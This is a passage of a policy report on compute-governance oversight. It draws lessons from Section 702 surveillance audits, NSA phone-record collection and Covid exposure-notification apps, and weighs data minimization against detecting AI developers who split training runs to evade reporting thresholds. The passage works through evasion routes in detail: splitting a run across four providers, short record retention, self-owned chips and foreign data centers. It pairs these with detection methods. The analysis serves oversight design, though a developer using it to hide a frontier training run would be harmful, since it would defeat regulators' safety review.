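Officials can also avoid controls by mislabeling a search. In 2021, Justice Department reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabeled FBI searches. In over 90 percent of them, staff had not marked the search as one for an American, which could remove the extra protections for Americans. The FBI also reported that over a three-month period it had made no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, a figure that the court said "strains credulity." A compute rule would avoid this weakness if it required the same log entry for every customer.

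Secrecy made the published figures less useful. Just Security points out that ODNI's 2025 report gave the total of 5,518 without mentioning the unrecorded searches. According to The American Prospect (2026), the court objected on March 17, 2026, to filter tools at agencies with access to the raw data, but the public learned of this only from a New York Times article on April 9. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, wrote that month that the opinion was still classified and that the FBI, NSA and CIA were reportedly using such tools. Lawmakers were then debating whether to renew Section 702. A compute rule could reduce this secrecy by setting a deadline for publishing every ruling that finds a violation, with customers' names removed.

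Auditors also need a secure position. The FBI created an internal audit office in 2020, but the inspector general found that it consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025, the FBI told the audit staff that their office would become part of another division and lose its own assistant director.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Mike Rounds wants to renew it through the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms. A warrant requirement, which they have long sought, would require a judge's approval before a search, whereas an audit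 can only find misuse afterward.

The outcome also matters to compute providers, because the 2024 law extended Section 702 to most service providers with access to equipment that may carry or store communications. This could include many data centers.

### Phone records left with the companies

Another way to limit searches is to leave the records with the companies. Until 2015, the NSA collected and stored Americans' phone records in bulk, which showed who called whom and when. Congress then ended the bulk collection and required the NSA to get records from the phone companies under court orders for specific targets.

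An order covered the target's calls and the calls of everyone who had been in contact with the target. In 2017, orders for 40 targets produced about 534 million records, including duplicates, or about 13 million per target. The judge approved the starting point of each search, but the rule did not limit how many people a search could reach.

In 2018, the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It could not separate them from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under its phone records program since 2015. A federal privacy board later found that the program had cost about $100 million in four years and had twice given the FBI new information. The NSA suspended the program in August 2019 and again deleted its records. The legal authority for the program expired in March 2020, and ODNI still described it as expired in April 2026.

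A compute rule could repeat the first mistake if it let officials request data on a customer and every company connected to it. An order should therefore name the first customer and limit the total number of customers searched. Before releasing any data, the provider could also report how many customers the search would cover, so that a judge could stop a search that was too broad.

### Searches by the provider or by the agency

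| | Provider searches its own records | Agency searches its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agency holds | Only the results | Every customer's records |
| Who can log the search | Both sides | Only the agency |
| Who learns of the suspicion | The provider's staff too | Only the agency |
| Searching several providers | One request to each | One search |
| Main risk | The provider sends too much, too little or the wrong data | Officials search without a record |

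It is better for the provider to run searches by default, because the provider and the agency then keep separate logs. If the agency deletes an entry from its log, an auditor who compares the two will find the gap. If the agency had its own copy of the records, it could run a search like those made with the FBI's filter without anyone outside the agency noticing.

The provider's answers also need checking, as the phone companies' errors showed. An auditor could include test searches with known answers, and the agency's software could reject any record outside the order. If a provider has a financial stake in a customer and might warn it of a search, a judge could let the agency copy only that customer's records and search them itself, while an outside body holds the hashes of the log.

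## Exposure-notification apps as a precedent

A search log is needed only when somebody holds records that officials could misuse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, engineers designed exposure-notification apps for millions of people so that no authority held the most sensitive records. The apps warned people that they had spent time near someone who later tested positive, without revealing to the government who had met whom.

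### Matching on each phone

Health workers normally trace contacts by interviewing patients, but a patient cannot name the strangers in a train carriage. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, proposed letting phones do this. The simplest version of their design works as follows:

1. Each phone holds a secret seed for the day and derives random-looking codes from it. If a code lasts 15 minutes, the phone needs 96 a day.
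2. The phone broadcasts its current code over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Nearby phones store the code with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of the distance.
3. If the owner tests positive and agrees, the phone sends a server the seed for the first day on which the owner was contagious.
4. The server publishes the seed. Every other phone downloads it, recalculates the codes and looks for them in its own memory.
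5. A phone that finds enough close matches warns its owner.

The phone makes each day's seed by hashing the previous day's. Anyone with a published seed can therefore work out the codes for later days, but not for earlier ones. After uploading a seed, the phone switches to a fresh random one so that nobody can keep tracking the phone's owner.

The server receives data on which codes infected users broadcast, but not on which phones picked them up. Phones also send dummy uploads, so someone watching network traffic cannot tell who has tested positive. However, a technically skilled user who notes when each code arrived may still be able to work out which acquaintance was infected.

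Google and Apple built a similar system into their phones in May 2020. By June 2021, 26 of 56 US states and territories had an app, and all of these apps used the system, according to *Exposure Notification* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

### Matching on a central server

Singapore's TraceTogether app, launched in March 2020, used a government server that created the codes and could connect each one to a registered user. Infected users uploaded the codes their phones had received, and the server looked up the people behind them. France's app used the ROBERT protocol, in which the server also created the codes and calculated the risk, but each phone had to query the server to find out whether its owner had been exposed.

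| | Google and Apple | Singapore | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the codes | The phone | The server | The server |
| What an infected user uploads | Keys to the phone's own codes | Codes the phone received | Codes the phone received |
| Where matching takes place | On every phone | On the server | On the server |
| Who can learn of an exposure | The phone's owner | The owner and the health authority | The owner, and the server under a pseudonym |

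As more infected users upload their lists, a central server can build a map of who meets whom. Pseudonyms offer little protection, because someone who knows part of a person's social circle can recognize it on the map. ROBERT's designers wanted to prevent this by sending the uploads through an anonymizing network. Troncoso and colleagues, who had designed the rival system, judged that this would not work.

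### How many infections the apps prevented

The most detailed evidence comes from England and Wales, where the National Health Service (NHS) launched an app based on the Google and Apple system on September 24, 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its first three months. About 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population, used the app regularly. It warned 4.4 contacts for each infected user who agreed to alert others, compared with 1.8 for human tracers. About 6 percent of the people it warned later reported a positive test, nearly the same share as among close contacts found by human tracers.

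The researchers estimated the effect in two ways. They used a model that multiplied the number of warnings by the share of recipients who were infected and by assumptions about how well recipients quarantined. They also made a statistical comparison of matched neighboring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch but different levels of app use. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to a full year.

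| Estimate | Period | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wymant and colleagues, model | To December 2020 | 284,000 (108,000 to 450,000) | 4,200 |
| Wymant and colleagues, comparison of areas | To December 2020 | 594,000 (317,000 to 914,000) | 8,700 |
| Kendall and colleagues, model | To September 2021 | 1 million (450,000 to 1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600 to 13,000) |

About 1.9 million people tested positive in the first period, so the app prevented 13 to 24 percent of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. Over the full year, it kept an estimated 44,000 people out of the hospital.

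None of these figures comes from a randomized experiment. People in areas with high uptake may have been more careful in other ways, in which case comparing areas would overstate the app's effect. The model avoids that problem but depends on how people reacted to a warning, and there was little data on this. Kendall and colleagues assumed that a warning reduced risky contacts by 60 percent until May 2021 and by 40 percent afterward. Some further support comes from an update in the fall of 2020 that made the app send 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user. The estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, although a national lockdown fell in the same period.

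Results elsewhere were much weaker. A study cited by Euronews (2021) found that 21.7 percent of people in Germany used a tracing app in 2020, compared with 3.3 percent in France. Both people in an encounter need the app, so the share of encounters covered falls faster than uptake. If people met at random, 28 percent uptake would cover about 8 percent of encounters, and 3.3 percent uptake would cover about 0.1 percent.

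Australia's COVIDSafe app, which used a central server, had higher uptake than Germany's but found only 17 close contacts in New South Wales that human tracers had missed. That was 0.07 percent of the total, according to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers the Western Pacific. The review also describes a test with 18 doctors in a Singapore hospital, in which TraceTogether detected none of the close contacts. Giving the authorities more data did not guarantee a useful app. But New South Wales had only 619 cases in those months, so human tracers could probably keep up without an app.

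Strong privacy protections did not guarantee trust either. Officials in six of the 11 US states that gave GAO information on this named fear of government surveillance as a leading obstacle, even though their apps did not collect location data.

### What health authorities could not learn

Troncoso and colleagues deliberately did not design their system to find the places where infections spread or to supply data for research. As a result, health officials in the nine US states GAO interviewed did not know who had received a warning, and without location data they could not see where people were catching the virus. The states also did not measure how quickly warnings arrived. Several asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention how to evaluate their apps, but the agency decided not to write further guidance, partly because the apps produced so little data.

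The NHS could evaluate its app because it had collected slightly more data. Users entered the first half of their postcode when they installed the app, which then sent anonymous data packets every day. Wymant and colleagues needed the postcodes to compare local areas. Even with these data, Kendall and colleagues could not tell whether positive results on different days came from the same person.

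Google and Apple had to approve the data the NHS app collected, as did the UK's privacy regulator. In April 2021, the two companies blocked an update, as Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*, reported. It would have asked users who tested positive to share a list of the venues they had visited. Users could have refused, but the companies' terms did not allow an app to send location data to a health authority, according to Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?*

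The NHS had little choice but to accept, because its own earlier design had missed too many encounters, according to The Independent's *NHS Covid-19 app update intended to help easing of lockdown delayed*. Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy?*, argues that the companies' legitimate success in making digital products gave them illegitimate influence over health policy. Their refusal protected users' data, but it also meant that two private companies, rather than a parliament, decided how much a health service could ask of consenting patients.

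### A broken promise and a careless log

The privacy statement for Singapore's TraceTogether app at first promised that the government would use its data only for contact tracing, according to *Singapore Police Can Access Data In COVID-19 Contact Tracing Tag And App* (Chee, 2021). On January 4, 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, citing a general law that lets them demand any data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). The government changed the privacy statement that day. The police had already used the app's data in a murder case, according to *TraceTogether debacle shows Singapore needs better data protection* (Siew, 2021).

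In February, the government introduced a bill on police use of the data. Requests would face two checks, both inside the police. They would have to come from an officer of at least inspector rank and pass through the criminal investigation department, according to Tan's speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*.

The decentralized system failed in a different way. In February 2021, the security firm AppCensus told Google that Android phones were writing the codes they sent and received into the system log, a file that engineers use to find faults. More than 400 preinstalled apps had permission to read such logs, according to The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn’t* (2021). The log could reveal whether the phone's owner had been near an infected person, and sometimes contained details that identified the phone. AppCensus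 found no app that had collected this data. Its co-founder Joel Reardon said Google could fix the problem by deleting one line of code. Another co-founder, Serge Egelman, said Google had repeatedly dismissed the firm's concerns until journalists contacted the company. Google said it had started fixing the problem immediately.

Google could fix the log with a software update, and each phone held only its owner's encounters. In Singapore the software worked as intended, and the police could get the data because the government had it. Only a change in the law could limit their access.

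### Where the comparison with compute oversight breaks down

The apps depended on people who wanted to protect others. Troncoso and colleagues assumed that infected users would act responsibly, and did not try to detect those who didn't. Only about 40 to 55 percent of NHS app users who tested positive agreed to alert their contacts, but the app still helped because every warning can prevent infections. Half of the reports would not be enough for a compute regulator, because the missing half might include the developers it most needs to know about, such as those that split their computing to stay below the threshold. The provider therefore has to report when a customer crosses the threshold, whether or not the customer agrees.

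Pseudonyms also give less privacy when there are few participants. One random code among millions reveals almost nothing, but an outsider can often guess which of a dozen AI developers a pseudonym stands for. Low uptake, however, is not a problem when only a few companies need to take part. At its peak, the NHS app had contact tracing switched on for 29 percent of the people old enough to use it, while a law that binds the few cloud companies able to host frontier training would cover nearly every large run on rented chips.

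Exposure-notification apps could do the matching on the phone because the phone's owner was the person who had to act. With a large training run, the regulator has to find out. Crossing-only reporting still keeps the matching local, because the provider does it on its own machines. A rule could also copy the apps' warning by requiring the provider to first tell a customer that it had passed 10^25 operations and give it 14 days to declare the run. The provider would report the customer only if it received no proof of a declaration. Honest developers would appear in the regulator's files only through their own declarations, but a dishonest developer would gain two weeks to hide evidence.

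Chip makers and cloud companies could set the rules, as Google and Apple did. Nvidia's attestation service already determines which readings a chip sends. Cloud companies that also develop AI models would be writing rules for themselves. To prevent this, the law should list the data fields, and the regulator should publish the technical specification and decide on changes to it.

### Lessons for a compute rule

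Technical limits on how data can be used are stronger than promises. Singapore could change its privacy statement in a day, but no government can obtain contact lists from a server that never received them. Compute oversight can achieve this only in part, because providers need billing records and a court can demand them. The regulator's own system can still be built to accept only reports that a threshold has been crossed, with a few fixed fields. An agency that later wanted every customer's monthly chip-hours would need new software at every provider, which would be hard to arrange quietly.

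Before the first report, the regulator should also decide how it will measure success. Useful figures include the share of alarms that were false and the number of days between a run crossing the threshold and the provider reporting it. The regulator could also check providers' reports against developers' own declarations. If developers declared 20 runs above the threshold on rented chips and providers independently detected 17 of them, the providers missed 15 percent of the declared runs. The miss rate could be higher for runs that developers try to hide. The regulator could publish these figures without naming any customer.

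Outside experts need to test the finished software as well as the design. The Android codes leaked through an ordinary debugging log, and a provider's compute meter will write logs too. A deadline for fixing reported flaws would keep a company from setting them aside.

Finally, the apps had a natural end. The last participating countries left the EU server linking their national apps by February 2023, and the EU then shut it down, according to the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*. AI training will not end the way a pandemic does, so a compute rule needs an expiry date that forces lawmakers to decide whether to renew it.

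## Whether collecting less data lets evaders escape

A compute rule, unlike a contact-tracing app, also has to work on people who do not want to be found. High thresholds, separate codes and early deletion protect ordinary customers, but also anyone who is hiding a training run. The main concern is compute structuring, which means splitting or altering computing jobs so that none triggers a reporting duty. The name comes from finance, where structuring means breaking up a large transaction to avoid a report meant to prevent money laundering.

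### The case for linked records

When a customer splits a training run, each part can look ordinary. Detecting the run requires knowing the size of every part and that all the parts belong to the same customer. A regulator that is told only about customers above 10^26 operations has neither piece of information. It also cannot recover the information later if the providers have deleted the records or never linked them.

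Missing a run is also a more serious mistake than making an unnecessary inquiry. The inquiry takes up some of a company's time, while the missed run could produce a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has assessed. Egan and Heim, who proposed a compute threshold, wrote that it would need collaboration among providers and with the government to limit evasion.

Some developers would also split their training across clouds without meaning to hide anything. A company may rent from several because none has enough free chips, and then fail to add up the total. This mistake would show up only in linked records.

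### The case against a wide net

Linking only helps if the records start well below the threshold, and a low starting point covers many customers. A company uses 10^24 operations in 18 months if it keeps about 53 H100s busy, which fit in seven eight-chip servers. Banks, drug companies and university departments can need that much. Most will never train a frontier model, but their computing histories would be on file, where hackers could steal them and officials could find new uses for them.

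A developer determined to hide a run may also avoid the providers that report. Collecting more data from those providers would then add more records about people with nothing to hide, and investigators would spend their time on false alarms while the hidden run took place elsewhere.

The value of broad data collection depends on how many violators would still rent from providers covered by the rule, under an identity the providers can recognize. Careless companies would, and so would some dishonest ones, because large clusters are hard to find elsewhere, but a well-funded group with its own chips would not. Nobody has measured how many violators are of each kind, so neither side can settle the argument with data.

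### How to detect a split run

Seferis and Fist propose the most detailed method for detecting compute structuring. It works on one customer at a time:

1. Software sorts the customer's jobs by total operations, speed and bandwidth, and keeps those that could be training.
2. For every period between the first job and the last, it adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, because the parts of one training run normally have to share their results.
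4. It also combines the two kinds of jobs.
5. If a sum reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches a set limit, the software marks the customer for inspection.

The list of jobs includes those that a customer has submitted but that have not yet started, so the software can raise an alarm before the run finishes.

The method needs three things that data minimization tends to remove:

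- a customer code that is the same at every provider;
- records of jobs from about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold;
- a window of about 18 months, the longest time that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on a frontier model.

Most large training runs take around 100 days. If oversight forced a developer to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist would count that as "effectively safe," because other companies would have moved ahead and regulators would have had time to react. This is reasonable if the danger comes from having the most advanced model. It is less convincing for a danger that doesn't depend on being ahead, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the model could do the same harm three years later.

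Seferis and Fist support the method with arguments about each kind of structuring, but have not tested it on real data. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not resemble frontier training. Some of their arguments need no experiment, such as the argument that a developer can disguise a job only by adding activity, which cannot reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. But the number of ordinary customers the method would flag can be found only by testing. Providers could run it on old billing records, after an auditor had split the records of some known large runs into parts.

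The speed limit, which corresponds to about 2,600 H100s, could cause many of the false alarms. In the published algorithm, reaching it is enough to trigger an inspection, regardless of the total number of operations. A company that used 3,000 H100s for a single week would be flagged even though it had performed less than one percent of 10^26 operations and spent about $1 million. Requiring a company to reach both the speed limit and the limit on total operations would prevent this false alarm, but the alarm for a real split run would come much later.

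### One run in twenty parts

Suppose a developer divides a training run of 10^26 operations into 20 equal jobs, which run one after another over 18 months and rotate among four providers. Each job uses 5 × 10^24 operations, which takes about 5,300 H100s running for 27 days. By the end, each provider has hosted five jobs totaling 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

The last column of the table shows how many H100s another customer would have to keep busy throughout the look-back window to appear in the same records. The window is 18 months in every row except the last.

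| Design | What the records show about the split run | Other customers on file |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider reports customers above 10^26 | Nothing | Above 5,300 H100s |
| Each provider reports customers above 10^25, using its own codes | Four customers that seem unrelated | Above 530 H100s |
| The same, with a shared code | One customer above 10^25 at each of four providers | Above 530 H100s |
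| Shared code, records from 10^24 | The full 10^26 | Above 53 H100s |
| The same, but providers delete records after six months | At most 3.3 × 10^25, a third of the run | Above 160 H100s |

Depending on the design, the regulator sees either the whole run or none of it. Keeping records only briefly hinders detection nearly as much as a high threshold does, because a shared code cannot link jobs whose records the providers have already deleted.

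Even under the fourth design, the total reaches 10^26 only when the last job ends, and by then the developer has the finished model. The regulator should therefore ask questions earlier, for instance at half the threshold (5 × 10^25), which the customer in the example would reach after ten jobs, or nine months.

A lower threshold can catch split runs even if providers share no data with each other. If nine providers together host 10^26 operations, at least one of them must host more than 1.1 × 10^25. With fewer than ten providers, a threshold of 10^25 at each one therefore guarantees at least one report on any split run of 10^26, provided that the window is as long as the run and each provider recognizes all the customer's accounts. Fewer than ten providers may be able to host frontier training, but more could host a 5,300-chip job because it is much smaller. If 19 could, the threshold would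 have to fall to 5 × 10^24 to give the same guarantee.

The regulator can use reports at 10^25 to choose which customers' totals to compare across providers, though a report does not prove that anyone split a run. Far fewer customers exceed 10^25 than 10^24.

### Adding totals without pooling the records

Providers can compare totals without a common database. They can use secure addition to add up a customer's operations, much as courts can add up their secret orders without showing one another the figures.

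After nine months, the four providers in the example have hosted 15, 15, 10 and 10 units of 10^24 operations. Each pair of providers agrees on a random number. One adds it to its total and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel out when the four totals are added.

| Provider | Own total | Random numbers added | Random numbers subtracted | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 37 + 12 + 54 | None | 118 |
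| B | 15 | 81 + 29 | 37 | 88 |
| C | 10 | 63 | 12 + 81 | −20 |
| D | 10 | None | 54 + 29 + 63 | −136 |
| Sum | 50 | 276 | 276 | 50 |

The regulator receives the numbers in the last column and adds them to get 50, or 5 × 10^25 operations. It cannot tell how much any one provider contributed.

If the regulator did this for every customer, it would still learn each one's total. The providers can prevent this by extending the calculation to compare the hidden sum with a limit and reveal only whether the sum exceeds it. A secure comparison takes more computing than an addition, but a few thousand comparisons a month should not be a problem.

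A customer's total compute use is also enough to clear most customers. If all of a customer's jobs together fall below the limit, no combination of them can be a single run split into parts that exceeds it. The provider therefore needs to share when each job ran and which jobs exchanged data, both of which Seferis and Fist's method requires, only for customers whose total is above the limit.

The parts fit together as follows:

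1. Each provider keeps monthly totals for 18 months and adds a customer to the joint calculation once its own total for that customer passes 10^24 operations.
2. Every month, the providers calculate whether each customer's combined total has passed 5 × 10^25.
3. If it has, the regulator receives the customer's code and nothing else.
4. The providers stop deleting that customer's job records, and the regulator asks the customer to explain its use under the code.
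5. The name stays in escrow unless the customer fails to explain its use.

Suppose 3,000 customers pass 10^24 operations and 12 of them pass 5 × 10^25. A central register would give the regulator 3,000 computing histories, while the joint calculation would give it 12 codes. Both would detect the split run at the same time.

Applying the limit to each customer's total at a provider, instead of to single jobs, also stops customers from escaping the joint calculation by splitting their work into smaller jobs. With nine providers, a customer who stays below 10^24 operations at each one can keep no more than 9 × 10^24 operations out of the calculation, or 9 percent of the threshold.

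One drawback of the design is that each provider has to send a number for every code, including a zero for companies it does not serve, because a missing number would reveal which suppliers a company uses. Three of the four providers could also work together to calculate the fourth's figure whenever the total becomes known. A provider could also protect a customer by entering a figure that is too low, so auditors have to compare the entries with bills.

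With less data, the regulator also cannot browse the records for patterns nobody had thought of, and it needs the preserved job records or the customer's own files to tell one training run from 20 unrelated projects. This slows the investigation, but a run that takes 18 months leaves time for it.

Political agreement may be harder to reach than the software is to build. Seferis and Fist see coordination among the United States, Europe and China as the main obstacle, because they have different laws and would need a common procedure. They suggest that providers could begin exchanging key information voluntarily. Secure addition might make that easier, because competitors would not have to show each other their customers' figures, though they would still need legal advice on antitrust.

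### Deterrence and falling costs

A regulator does not have to detect every hidden run if the likely punishment makes hiding one a bad investment. Suppose a hidden model would be worth $300 million to its developer and the computing costs $140 million. If the regulator detects the run, the developer loses the model and pays a fine. The expected profit in millions of dollars, with p as the chance of detection, is:

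300 × (1 − p) − 140 − fine × p

Without a fine, the developer expects to lose money only if p is above 53 percent. A fine of $200 million lowers that threshold to 32 percent, and a fine of $1 billion lowers it to 12 percent. A government can therefore make up for some missing data with higher penalties. Large fines also make mistaken accusations more harmful, so the regulator needs good evidence before it accuses anyone. Fines do little to deter a group that expects never to pay, such as one protected by a foreign state.

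Deterrence gets harder as computing becomes cheaper and algorithms improve. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a framework from the research organization RAND in which each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper, so more actors have a reason to acquire it. This widens the gap between demand for the capability and the access a government is willing to allow.

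Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. In the example, the hidden model would then cost $47 million after one year. If it were still worth $300 million, the chance of detection needed for a $200 million fine to deter evasion would rise from 32 to 51 percent. The run would also need only 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so a rule with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

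A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold every year. But after three years, the same ability would need less than 4 × 10^24 operations, and a threshold that low would cover any customer that kept about 200 H100s busy for 18 months. Eventually the records would include a large share of all business computing. Compute oversight can delay the spread of a dangerous ability for some years, and governments would have to use that time to prepare other defenses.

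### Computing that provider records miss

Some training runs leave no trace in a compute provider's customer records, however detailed those records are. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that recent advances in distributed training weaken rules that depend on the size of a single computing cluster. The paper recommends several countermeasures:

- protecting and encouraging whistleblowers;
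- tracking chips;
- forensic accounting, which looks for unexplained spending in a company's books;
- thresholds for clusters based on memory as well as computing capacity.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, makes related proposals for an international agreement. It proposes that governments locate and begin tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day the agreement starts, so that few remain for secret projects. The United States and China could then carry out inspections at random or where they suspected a violation. MIRI also argues that a large secret network would need so many technicians to set up and maintain that nobody could rely on all of them to stay silent. Seferis and Fist add that on-chip checks may become necessary if decentralized training advances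 further.

Most of these measures are compatible with data minimization because they collect information about chips or a particular suspect instead of about every cloud customer. Forensic accounting is the most intrusive, so it should require a concrete suspicion.

Developers that own their data centers create a similar gap, because no independent provider bills them. Anyone who could pay for the run in the example could also afford to own the chips. At $30,000 each, 5,300 H100s cost about $160 million, compared with $140 million to rent the computing, although an owner also needs a building, electricity and staff. The chip seller has a record of the purchase, but Heim and Egan point out that export controls give no direct control over later resales. A rule for self-owned sites therefore needs to require registration of large purchases and resales, followed by inspections or signed usage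 records from the chips.

When a data center is abroad, the records may exist but belong to a company that the regulator has no authority over. The United States has tried to extend its authority through export rules on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule still applies after the American chips are built into a foreign-made product.

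The rule would also apply to the split run if the developer were headquartered in China. Its limit of about 760 H100s applies to the capacity a customer can use at one time, and each of the 20 jobs uses seven times that much, so running them consecutively wouldn't avoid the limit. The operator would need a license starting with the first job if that job ran in one data center or several linked ones, and no one would have to keep an 18-month history to determine this.

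But the rule covers only companies from certain countries. If a developer from another country rented chips in a foreign data center, the American government would depend on the regulator in the data center's country for information. The two regulators could include their providers in the same secure addition and exchange a code only when the combined total passed the limit. Without such an agreement, lowering the domestic floor from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would add thousands of American customers to the records without revealing anything about the run abroad.
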